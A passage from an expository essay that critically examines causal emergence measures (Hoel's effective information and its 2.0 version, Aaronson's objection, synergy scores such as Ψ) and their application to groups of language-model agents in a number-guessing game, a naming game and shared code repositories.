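Isolated copies of one language model could pass in the same way. Stopping one member would help distinguish the copies from a team, but the single-agent model cannot represent that intervention because it treats the group's joint action as one variable.

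## Can a coarse description carry more causal information than a detailed one?

Causal abstraction judges a coarse model by whether it predicts the same effects of interventions as the detailed model. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further and argues that causes and effects can be more tightly linked at a coarse scale than at the fine scale beneath it, which he calls causal emergence. This is surprising, because anyone who knows which agents sold can work out how many did, but not the other way round. Whether the claim holds depends on how we measure the strength of a causal link.

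### Measuring causation in bits

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a measure called effective information, which Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced in 2003. It applies to a system that has a finite number of states, $n$, and moves from one to the next with known probabilities. The calculation has three steps:

1. Set the system to each of its $n$ states with equal probability, 1/n.
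2. Work out the probabilities of the states that follow.
3. Calculate the mutual information between the state we set and the state that follows, which is the number of bits that knowing one tells us about the other.

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. In symbols,

$$EI = H(E) - H(E \mid C),$$

where $H(E)$ is our uncertainty about the next state if we don't know which state we set, and $H(E \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains if we do.

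Effective information is calculated by setting the system to each of its states equally often, so it depends only on the transition probabilities. This makes it a measure of causation rather than of how often the system happens to visit each state. Ordinary mutual information between past and future changes with the data, as *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) explains, so a system that rarely leaves one state will score low however reliable its transitions are.

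A switch that turns a light on and off has 1 bit of effective information. A dial with 256 positions that sets 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits. A system has zero effective information if every state is equally likely to lead to any state, or if every state leads to the same next state, because in both cases it makes no difference which state we set.

### Seven states that behave alike

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random, and from the eighth, it stays where it is. This could describe an agent that switches at random between seven tasks while it is busy, but never starts again once it is idle.

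If we set each of the eight states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the eight, so $H(E)$ is 3 bits. Seven times out of eight, knowing the state we set still leaves seven possibilities, so

$$EI = 3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.544 \text{ bits}.$$

If we merge the first seven states into one, "busy", then busy always leads to busy and idle always leads to idle. If we set each state half the time, the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has 0.456 bits more effective information than the detailed one, and this difference is the amount of causal emergence.

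The gain in this example comes from noise. The busy agent's next task is random, and the coarse description ignores which task it is. But a system with no randomness can show the same gain if several causes share an effect. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Scott Aaronson describes a variant in which all seven states lead to state 1. The next state is now certain, but we can infer little from it about which state came before.

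Hoel separates these two sources. Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor and 0 if its successor is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if all next states are equally likely overall and 1 if every state leads to the same one. Then

$$EI = \log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy}).$$

| | Seven states move at random among themselves | All seven lead to state 1 |
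|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 0.18 | 1 |
| Degeneracy | 0 | 0.82 |
| Effective information, eight states | 0.544 bits | 0.544 bits |
| Effective information, two states | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Merging states always shrinks $\log_2 n$, which lowers the score. Causal emergence occurs when determinism minus degeneracy rises enough to offset this.

### Aaronson's objection to the weights

Aaronson, a computer scientist, calls the whole effect a normalization issue. The detailed calculation starts the agent in each of its eight states equally often, so the agent starts out busy seven times in eight. The coarse calculation starts it out busy only half the time, so the two scores come from different experiments.

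The gain disappears if we use the same weights for both descriptions. With one-eighth on each state, both carry 0.544 bits. With half the weight on idle and one-fourteenth on each task, both carry 1 bit. The detailed state always predicts the future at least as well as the coarse state, because we can compute the coarse state from the detailed one.

Hoel had already acknowledged that choosing a coarse model changes the weights, and he attributes the gain to this change. He compares a causal system to a noisy telephone line. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that such a line has a maximum rate of reliable communication, which a sender can reach only by using the right mix of signals. Hoel likens a coarse description to a code that picks a better mix. Someone sending a message through the eight-state system should make it idle half the time, but they could do this just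 as well using the detailed description. An ordinary environment also may not put the system into its various states in the same proportions.

Aaronson reports that a five-page response from Hoel did not change his mind. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel says that Aaronson misunderstood the theory. Hoel later argued that each scale needs its own weights, because otherwise someone testing a light switch would have to weight "on" and "off" by the number of atoms involved. This fairly describes how people test switches, and it justifies giving busy and idle equal weight, but it doesn't justify giving the detailed description different weights and then comparing the scores.

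### Do other measures give the same result?

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, asked whether the effect depends on effective information. They applied a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields to a system with 16 states in two groups of eight. The system always jumps from one group to the other, so at the coarse scale it alternates between ON and OFF, however noisy the jumps between individual states are.

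They also weighted the interventions in three ways: equally, by how often the system visits each state, and only among states similar to the current one. The choice matters because a causal claim depends on which alternatives we consider. For example, if your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it looks like just as much of a cause, unless we exclude the possibility of her watering it.

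Every measure except one showed causal emergence under some conditions, especially when the fine scale was noisy. The exception, average effective information with states weighted by how often they occur, never rose at the coarse scale. Comolatti and Hoel accept that Aaronson was right about this case, but reply that individual transitions still showed gains with these weights, and that the weighted average is mutual information, which isn't normally a measure of causation.

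They trace the agreement between measures to two ingredients. For a cause $c$ and an effect $e$,

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(e \mid c), \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - P(e \mid \text{not } c).$$

Sufficiency is high if the cause reliably brings about the effect. Necessity is high if the effect rarely happens without it.

In the eight-state example, working on task 1 leads to task 3 with probability 1/7, while being busy leads to being busy with probability 1. These probabilities are for different effects, so the increase may not be a real gain in sufficiency. It is easier to guarantee that an agent will do something than that it will do task 3.

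A fairer comparison keeps the effect the same, say "the agent is busy at the next step". Working on task 1 and being busy are then both fully sufficient, but they differ in necessity. With equal weights, the necessity of working on task 1 is 1/7, because six of the other seven states also lead to a busy agent, while the necessity of being busy is 1. Being busy still has the higher necessity under unequal weights, as long as the other tasks have some weight, so Aaronson's objection doesn't apply to this gain.

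This is a numerical version of the point that List and Menzies made about the list of sellers and Yablo made about "scarlet". The coarse cause fits the effect better, but anything we can predict from it we can also predict from the detailed state.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, rebuilt the theory on sufficiency and necessity, and the journal *Patterns* published the new version in January 2026. For a whole system, he adds the average sufficiency and necessity and subtracts 1, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. He also uses an alternative based on determinism and degeneracy:

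$$CP = \text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy} = \frac{EI}{\log_2 n}.$$

CP stands for "causal primitives", Hoel's name for these basic ingredients. The new score removes the reward for having many states.

The other change is that Hoel now measures what each scale contributes instead of looking for a single best one. He follows a path from the most detailed description to a coarse one, merging states step by step, and credits each scale with the increase in CP over the scale before it. The path ends at the description with the highest CP or, if several tie, at the one that merges the least.

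We can follow such a path for the busy agent by merging one more task at a time:

| States left | Effective information (bits) | CP | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.544 | 0.18 | |
| 7 | 0.592 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Just over half of the total gain, 0.82, comes from the last step. Hoel calls such a system "top-heavy". He uses emergent complexity, the entropy of the scales' shares of the gain, to measure how evenly the gain is spread. It is zero if one scale accounts for the whole gain, and highest if all scales contribute equally.

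These shares are hard to interpret as amounts of causation. The seven tasks behave identically, so the last merger does nothing that the earlier ones didn't, yet it gets 14 times as much credit as the first. The difference comes from the arithmetic, because idle gets a larger share of the equal weights and the divisor $\log_2 n$ shrinks as the number of states falls.

The two versions of the theory can also give different results on whether a description is an improvement. In the ten-agent market, let the state be the set of agents that have sold so far. If five or more have sold, all ten have sold by the next step; otherwise nothing changes.

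| Description | States | Effective information (bits) | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents have sold | 1,024 | 4.19 | 0.42 |
| How many have sold | 11 | 2.05 | 0.59 |
| Which agents have sold, with all sets of five or more merged | 387 | 8.60 | 1 |
| Fewer than five, or at least five | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |

Counting the sellers loses about half of the causal information according to the original theory, but strengthens the causal links according to version 2.0. The description in the third row scores well on both measures because it merges only the sets that lead to the same outcome.

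Hoel's rule would end the path at this third description, so the split between fewer than five and at least five would add nothing. List and Menzies favoured "at least five" because they took one outcome, whether all ten sell, as given. Hoel's theory uses the same states for causes and effects, so predicting exactly which four agents will have sold also requires tracking which four have sold already. Someone who cares only about a crash would do better to choose the effect first, then look for the coarsest cause that predicts it.

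### Does the new version answer Aaronson?

Version 2.0 still gives the states at each scale equal weight. Hoel says this is no longer necessary, because CP can rise even if the coarse weights follow directly from the detailed ones. His example has eight states in two groups of four, where each state leads at random to any member of its own group. The detailed description and the one that records only the group each carry 1 bit of effective information, so there is no emergence under the original theory. With the formula based on determinism and degeneracy, however, CP rises from 0.33 to 1.

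CP is higher for the coarse description, although both descriptions carry the same one bit of information. CP is this information divided by 3 for the detailed description, which has eight states, and by 1 for the coarse description, which has two. The busy agent gives a similar result if we weight its eight original states equally and use the matching weights for busy and idle. Both descriptions then carry 0.544 bits, while CP rises from 0.18 to 0.54.

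So Hoel is right that causal emergence in the new sense doesn't depend on equal weights. But the new sense is weaker, because it means only that the coarse description comes closer to the maximum information possible for its number of states than the detailed description comes to its own maximum. The coarse description doesn't have to carry more information. Aaronson's objection still defeats the claim that a coarse description can contain causal information missing from the detailed one.

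### From one path to all of them

Hoel's path through the scales is only one of many. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) score every grouping and measure its gain over the best finer grouping beneath it. They call the groupings with positive gains the emergent hierarchy.

In one example with five states, the system starts in a source state, passes through a two-state cycle, and ends in one of two final states. Only five of the 52 possible groupings make any causal contribution. The grouping into source, cycle and end contributes the most, as we would hope. Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which only one coarse grouping, out of 877 possible groupings, contributes anything beyond the detailed description.

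The credits generally don't add up to the system's total CP, so they aren't strictly shares of it. They are more useful for finding promising groupings to test.

### When merged states have different effects

Critics have also objected that the original theory can merge states that we ought to keep apart. Suppose a market run by AI agents is calm, nervous or crashed, and changes from one hour to the next with these probabilities:

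| State now | Calm next | Nervous next | Crashed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Nervous | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Crashed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With three separate states, the effective information is 0.732 bits. Merging calm and nervous into "open" raises it to 0.758 bits, the highest score of any grouping. But a calm market never crashes within the hour, while a nervous one crashes a fifth of the time. Making the market "open" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, since its effect depends on which of the two states the market is put in. Hoel gets a definite crash risk only by averaging the two states equally. The result, 10%, is wrong for both, and an operator may have no way to make the market calm or nervous with equal probability.

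The order of the calculation matters too. The risk of a crash over two hours is 19% if we merge the states before running the model, but 14% if we merge them afterwards. The 19% figure is too high because the coarse model treats an open market as always equally likely to be nervous or calm, when most markets still open after an hour are calm.

Even the best grouping can depend on how often we observe the system. If a nervous market crashed 30% of the time and became calm 50% of the time, the theory would keep the calm, nervous and crashed states separate if we observed hourly, but merge calm and nervous if we observed every two hours. It would be odd if the pattern's existence depended on how often we looked.

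Hoel's 2025 paper answers both problems well. Before scoring a grouping, he starts the system in every possible state and checks whether the detailed and coarse models predict the same movements between groups for five steps. He discards any grouping that fails, even slightly. Merging calm and nervous fails at the first step because the coarse model predicts a 10% risk where the detailed one gives 0% or 20%. This check resembles the two-route test from causal abstraction and is a large part of why the coarse model can be trusted.

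Jansma and Hoel drop the check, however. They report that it made no significant difference to their results, but don't show the data. Without the check, merging calm and nervous raises CP from 0.46 to 0.76, so the misleading description would again count as emergent. Whether version 2.0 meets these objections therefore depends on which paper one follows. Anyone who keeps the check would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, because probabilities estimated from real data would almost never match exactly.

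### Is the emergence in the system or in our knowledge of it?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst raises a different doubt in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020). He argues that Hoel's approach to causation supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what is informative to someone studying or manipulating a system. He suggests understanding Hoel's macrostates as "real patterns", an idea from Daniel Dennett that Ladyman and Ross developed. On this view, a pattern is real if it lets us predict something more efficiently than a full list of the details would.

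Hoel replied in 2025 that macrostates do reduce uncertainty about causes and effects, and that nobody knows whether all such uncertainty comes from our ignorance. He concedes that causal emergence disappears if the finest scale has no randomness and no two of its states have the same effect, but he thinks very few scientific models are like this. A model of the entire universe might be, but nobody could intervene on the universe from outside.

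For language-model agents, the answer depends partly on what we include in the state. Their random choices of words usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output is determined by a starting number. If the state includes the generator's internal state, much of the noise disappears, along with the emergence that depended on it. Emergence from shared effects would remain, as it does in the ten-agent market, where nothing is random after the first sales. Dewhurst's reading seems better here. Whether five or more agents have sold is a fact about the market, but how much this description improves on the alternatives depends on what we chose to record.

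### Applying the theory to groups of AI agents

To use either version on a real group, we would need to list the group's states and know the probability of every move between them. This quickly becomes impossible as the group grows. If each of 50 agents has either sold or not, there are about 1.1 quadrillion states. The largest systems that Jansma and Hoel analyse have 40 states, enough for five such agents but not six. They use a shortcut for systems of that size, because checking every grouping is feasible only for very small ones.

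Language-model agents are much harder to describe than sellers. An agent's next action can depend on all the text it has read and written so far (its context), and two agents rarely have exactly the same context. Researchers would have to summarise these contexts before starting, perhaps as "working", "waiting" and "stuck". The theory allows this, since Comolatti and Hoel say that the "microscale" can be any chosen level of detail, but the choice affects the result. If a log distinguishes 1,000 tasks for busy agents and has a single entry for idle ones, the detailed description of our busy agent carries only 0.011 bits. Merging the tasks still gives 1 bit, so the apparent emergence is greater than with seven tasks, even though only the log's level of detail has changed.

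A further difficulty is that Jansma and Hoel assume the transition probabilities are known and no hidden factor influences successive states. Methods such as the one in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) look for causal emergence in recorded data instead. But records of AI agents may reflect a common cause, such as news that isolated copies of one model all react to. A transition table built from these records could make the number of sellers look like a strong cause when it has no effect. Researchers could avoid this mistake by including the news in the state or by setting the agents' states themselves.

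None of the studies described here applies causal emergence to a population of AI agents. Version 2.0 has been worked out on small, artificial systems, and Jansma and Hoel describe their results as a proof of principle. Hoel lists earlier applications of the theory to brain scans and gene networks, and suggests that the new version could help people understand neural networks and make AI safer.

### A proposal for coding agents

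The most concrete proposal for AI agents comes from software engineering. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) studies how a fault could spread when many coding agents work in a shared code repository. Two proposed changes are "in contention" if they are open at the same time and modify the same file.

Russo distinguishes failures that share a common cause from faults that spread through interaction between agents. In a hypothetical example, one agent rewrites a billing function so that it wrongly leaves out the last day of each period. Another agent finds that its test now fails, and changes its code to match. Undoing the original change no longer fixes the problem, because the second agent's code still counts 30 days in March. If several changes had failed their tests only because of the faulty function, repairing it would have fixed them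 all.

Russo reconstructed contention among 33,105 changes written by agents in 2,731 public repositories. Thirteen of the repositories contained 42.5% of the changes. These thirteen had so much contention that, according to the model, a fault would keep spreading if it crossed one link in twenty. The records show where faults could travel but do not measure how often they do.

As a next step, Russo proposes testing for causal emergence by comparing a detailed description of the faults with a grouped one. This comparison could easily mislead. In a worked example, the detailed description scores 0.811 bits and the grouped one 0.918, the same values as for four and three states in the busy agent's path. But the detailed description also scores 0.918 if its states have the weights that the grouping implies, so the whole gain comes from the change in weights.

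Russo would accept a positive result only if a simultaneous 95% confidence interval, which accounts for multiple comparisons, lay entirely above zero. This would guard against chance results but wouldn't answer Aaronson's objection, because with matching weights the grouped description can never carry more information than the detailed one, however much data Russo collects.

An experiment could avoid this problem by planting harmless faults in a test repository. If the grouped description records only how many heavily contended changes contain a fault, researchers could plant faults in the same number of these changes each time, vary which ones they choose, and compare how far the faults spread. If the spread were similar every time, that number would be useful to monitor and control, whatever its score in bits.

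## Can collective structure be measured from the agents' behaviour?

Hoel's theory is impractical for large groups of language-model agents. Another approach needs only a record of what each agent did over time. It compares how well the agents' actions predict the future when taken individually and when taken together.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, sorts the information that several sources carry about an outcome into three kinds. Unique information comes from one source only, redundant information is available from any of them, and synergistic information appears only when we combine them. In *Greater than the parts* (2022), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with our two eyes. We can still see colour with either eye closed, so information about colour is redundant,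 but the sense of depth that comes from combining two views is synergistic.

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or of two bits. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The outcome is still fifty-fifty if we know only one agent's choice, but certain if we know both.

| Outcome | Bits from agent 1 | Bits from agent 2 | Bits from both | Kind of information |
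|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's choice | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| The choice of two agents that always agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Whether the two choices differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Both choices, listed in order | 1 | 1 | 2 | Disputed |

For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$, the parts must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 \\ I(X_2;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2 \\ I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}. \end{aligned}$$

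There are three equations and four unknowns, so we must define one of the parts separately. A common choice, called MMI, sets the redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. This works for the first three rows of the table. For the last row, MMI gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. This is odd because the two agents choose independently, so it seems natural to say that each contributes one unique bit.

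Researchers have proposed many other definitions. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that some of the properties people want from such a definition are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose. They add that the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources. Researchers therefore need a shortcut to study a group of ten agents.

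### A score for the whole group

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, supply one. Let $V_t$ be a macro variable at time $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ the state of agent $k$. Their score, Ψ (psi), is the information that the macro variable carries about its own future, minus the sum of what each agent's state carries about that future:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

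If Ψ is above zero, they call the macro variable causally emergent. Suppose our two agents choose at random, except that a match is followed by another match nine times in ten, and a mismatch by another mismatch just as often. Neither agent's current choice alone helps predict whether they will match at the next step, but whether they match now gives 0.53 bits of information about it, so Ψ is 0.53 bits.

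Rosas and colleagues also define downward causation in these terms. If agent 1's next choice is the exclusive-or of the two agents' current choices, those choices together predict it, but neither does so alone. This is the harmless, delayed kind of downward causation, because the influence runs from one time step to the next.

Both definitions compare the macro variable with the agents taken separately. Rosas and colleagues require that the macro variable add nothing to a prediction based on the complete state of all the agents. Kim's sceptic could therefore accept every positive score and still maintain that the agents, taken together, cause all the effects.

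The result also depends on what we count as a part. Mediano and colleagues show that if we describe the exclusive-or pair by whether the agents' choices differ and what agent 1 chose, the synergistic bit becomes unique information. They consider this reasonable in a theory about wholes and parts. This dependence is less of a problem for AI agents than for brains, since separate agents are an obvious choice of parts.

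A more serious limitation is that Ψ can be positive even when the agents don't interact. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random and then repeat their own choice forever, and let the macro variable be the sum. The sum carries 1.5 bits about its own future, and each agent carries 0.5 bits about the sum's future, so Ψ is 0.5. If each agent repeats its last choice only nine times in ten, Ψ is still 0.16. Ψ is positive in both cases because predicting the sum takes information from both agents.

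### Why copies score below zero

Redundancy lowers Ψ. If ten agents always make the same choice, and the group keeps making that choice, their shared choice carries 1 bit of information about its own future. Each agent carries the same bit, and the formula subtracts it ten times, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. Rosas and colleagues treat a negative score as inconclusive because redundancy could be masking synergy.

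Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back what the formula subtracts too often. Their first correction is

$$\Psi' = \Psi + (n-1)\,\text{Red}_{\text{all}},$$

where $\text{Red}_{\text{all}}$ is the information that all $n$ agents share about the outcome. The ten copies now score −9 + 9 = 0, which is right, since the group is no more informative than any one of them. Further corrections deal with information shared by nine agents, then eight, and so on.

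They tested the method on a simulated flock of ten birds and on six recorded schools of ten fish, with the centre of the group as the macro variable:

| Group | Original score | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, birds don't avoid each other | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Flock, strong avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Schools of fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

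The original score fails to detect the most tightly coordinated flock and barely detects the fish. But after the complete correction, the rigid flock scores higher than the flock with moderate avoidance, which looks most like a real flock. Sas and colleagues call this result unexpected and want more tests before drawing a firm conclusion.

The correction also makes the score depend on how we define redundancy, whereas a positive original score counts as emergence under any of the usual definitions. Sas and colleagues use MMI, which tends to give high values for redundancy. For the two independent agents that repeat themselves, correcting with MMI raises the score from 0.5 to 1, although there was no copying to correct for.

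### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of AI agents playing a game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are. They are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

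Riedl explains why the game is hard on the project page for the paper (2026). If the target is 55 and all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Identical agents can alternate between these guesses forever. To win, some must guess 5 while others guess 6.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with ten agents per group and 200 groups in each of three conditions:

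- **Plain.** The prompt explained the game and recommended a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- **Persona.** Each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Thinking about others.** Agents had characters and were also asked to consider what the others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

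The third prompt partly suggests the result to the agents, since it mentions that other agents may be playing roles such as guessing higher or lower.

Riedl took the group's error, the total minus the target, as the macro variable, and computed three main measures. The first was Ψ, and the second was the synergistic information that two agents' current guesses carry about the pair's next guesses, taken as the median over all pairs. The third was how much information three agents' guesses together carry about the group's next error, and how much of that is missing from the best pair among them. Because the games were short, Riedl made these calculations possible by sorting each quantity into just two bins, roughly "low" and "high".

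Short records produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of itself. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total but breaks up any lasting roles. The other rearranges blocks of rounds. Riedl's main text describes this as preserving each agent's own behaviour and breaking the alignment between agents. But the appendix describes moving all the agents' rounds together, which keeps the agents aligned within a round and breaks up each agent's sequence. If the appendix is right, independent agents that tend to repeat themselves would usually score higher than their shuffled versions too.

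### What the measures found

On average, Ψ was above its shuffled level in all three conditions, even after Riedl removed each agent's linear trend over time. The evidence was strongest in the plain condition (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest when agents thought about others (p = 0.02). The test for synergy between pairs was passed by 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups whose agents thought about others. On the project page, Riedl describes both measures as significantly elevated when agents thought about others, but in the paper's main tests that condition has the weakest results on both.

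On the three-agent measure, trios of guesses helped to predict the group's next error in the third condition, where agents thought about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but not in the plain or persona conditions. However, the best pair in each trio predicted the error about as well as all three agents. Riedl concludes that alignment between pairs held these groups together and that the groups were "informationally redundant". So the groups that looked most collective did so mainly because of redundancy, not synergy among three or more agents.

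The results for pairs are also sensitive to the method. When Riedl used three bins instead of two, the answer depended on which baseline he removed first:

| Baseline removed | Plain | Persona | Thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's linear trend | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.991 |
| Simulated agents doing a simple binary search | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

The agents that thought about others were the only ones that showed no synergy under the first baseline and the only ones that showed it under the second. Riedl prefers the second baseline because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently. That reason is sensible, but the finding is weak evidence because it reverses when the baseline changes.

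The pair measure has a further problem. Its outcome is the joint next state of two agents, like the last row of the first table, and both definitions of redundancy that Riedl uses give a synergistic bit to two independent agents that only repeat themselves. Riedl also calls MMI the conservative choice because it tends to overstate redundancy. But the three equations give

$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \text{Red},$$

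so overstating redundancy also overstates synergy, by the same amount.

### Did synergy help the groups win?

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits Riedl's view that a team needs both shared goals and different roles.

Riedl also estimated how much the third prompt helped groups win by raising their synergy. The effect was about 3.4 percentage points (p = 0.053), which Riedl calls marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. Overall success didn't measurably change, so the prompt either had only a small effect or lowered success in some other way that cancelled the gain.

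Such an estimate requires that nothing else affects both synergy and success, which is hard to guarantee here. A game ends when the group wins, so groups that struggle have longer to develop patterns. Riedl therefore measured synergy over only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that finished sooner. This makes the comparison fairer, but an easy target or a lucky start could still affect both synergy and success.

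### How 3.5% can be highly significant

About 3.5% of individual groups had a Ψ that was significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet Riedl's combined p-value for all the groups was below 10⁻¹⁶. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, but its appendix suggests a reason.

Riedl used Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values together and calculates how often chance would produce a product that small. It includes every group, even those that are not significant on their own. If 200 groups each had a p-value of 0.18, none would be significant individually, but the combined p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶.

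The roughly 21 groups that passed can't account for the result on their own. With 200 shuffles per group, the smallest possible p-value under the usual formula is 1/201. Even if all 21 groups had that value, the combined result would not be unusual if the other 579 matched chance. The failing groups' p-values must therefore have tended to be lower than chance predicts. The appendix supports this. Before Riedl removed any trends, at least three-quarters of groups scored above the median of their own shuffled scores, compared with the half expected by chance.

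Another possibility is that the software recorded a p-value of exactly zero whenever no shuffle matched the real score, since a single zero would make the combined p-value zero. This seems less likely, because a similar test on the first 15 rounds gave a combined p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, with about 5% of groups passing.

The combined test supports the claim that groups tend to score slightly higher than their shuffled versions, but it doesn't show that any particular group is emergent. Part of the difference came from individual trends, since removing them lowered the typical excess from 0.187 to 0.073.

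### The same game with other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The last two columns give combined p-values for all three conditions:

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, thinking about others | Ψ | Three agents predict the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 | Below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 | Below 0.001 |
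| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 | Below 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 | 1.000 |

Personas seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen3, but thinking about others never beat personas alone by more than two points. Riedl reports strong evidence of emergence in the three larger models. For Gemini, the combined test of Ψ detected no emergence, but separate tests of the persona condition and the third condition did detect it.

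Of the Llama 8B groups, 3.3% passed the individual test of Ψ, almost the same share as for GPT-4.1, but Llama 8B's combined p-value was 1. Most of its groups were stuck alternating between too high and too low. Redundancy probably explains the result, because it lowers Ψ when all the agents move together like this.

A predictable group isn't necessarily an effective one. The guesses of Llama 8B's agents predicted the next error very well, but the group rarely won. Qwen3 won far more often without passing that test of predictability. Trios added information beyond the best pair in Qwen3, Gemini and the larger Llama, so the near-zero result for GPT-4.1 may not apply to every model.

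Some Qwen3 agents instead reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They didn't settle on the explanation that the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

### Changing the feedback instead of the prompts

All of these measures quantify prediction. Mediano and colleagues say the measures can support conclusions about interventions if the probabilities come from setting the agents' states, as Hoel's effective information requires. If the data are only observational, the measures show what predicts what. Riedl observed the guesses and randomised only the prompts.

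The experiment therefore shows that prompts changed how groups behaved, but not that synergy or the group's error changed anything. Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting synergy from identifying a cause and from controlling a system, but they also call the instruction to think about others a "control parameter" for the group. That is fair if it means that the prompt is the control. Experimenters can't set synergy directly, and a prompt that raises it also changes how each agent reasons.

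The feedback is much easier to control. It is a published aggregate, like the posted price, and the only way agents can affect each other during the game. Riedl always reported the true result, but an experimenter could change the message without directly altering the guesses.

For example, an experimenter could let a group play five rounds, then make two copies with identical histories. The experimenter would truthfully tell one copy that the total was too low, and tell the other that it was too high. Because the agents answer partly at random, the experimenter would repeat this many times and compare the next totals. If the totals differ between the copies, the published message is a cause of what the group does next. Running the test under all three prompts would show whether thinking about others makes agents respond more strongly to the message or in more varied ways.

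A second experiment could separate interaction from a common cause. A new group would receive the messages recorded from an earlier group with the same target, whatever the new agents guessed. They could not easily notice, because they never see the total. They would still share a model, a prompt and a stream of messages, but none of their guesses could influence anyone else. If these groups scored as high on Ψ and on the three-agent measure as groups with live feedback, the scores would not be evidence of interaction. If the live groups scored higher, the difference would measure how much the agents' influence on one another adds to the scores.

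## Do conventions among language-model agents shape what the agents do next?

The agents in Riedl's number game never saw one another's guesses, but they all received a message about the group's total. Conventions can form with even less shared information. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that a group follows even though another would have worked just as well, such as driving on the left. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language-model agents would form a convention if each agent knew only about its own encounters.

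### Twenty-four agents choose a name

They used the naming game, which researchers had already played with people. It repeats four steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random from a group of 24.
2. Each agent picks a name from a list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent sees the result and remembers its last five encounters, including both names and the points.

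The prompt describes a game with one partner. It doesn't mention a group or a change of partner, and nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair. Any convention is therefore a pattern the agents don't observe. Since they don't know they belong to a group, they can only choose names in response to what their partners did, not because they believe the group has a rule.

The groups still agreed on a letter. Each group consisted of copies of one model, either Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 (the 70-billion-parameter versions), or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A round is as many encounters as there are agents, and by round 15 everyone was using the same letter in all but the Llama 2 groups. Llama 3 groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

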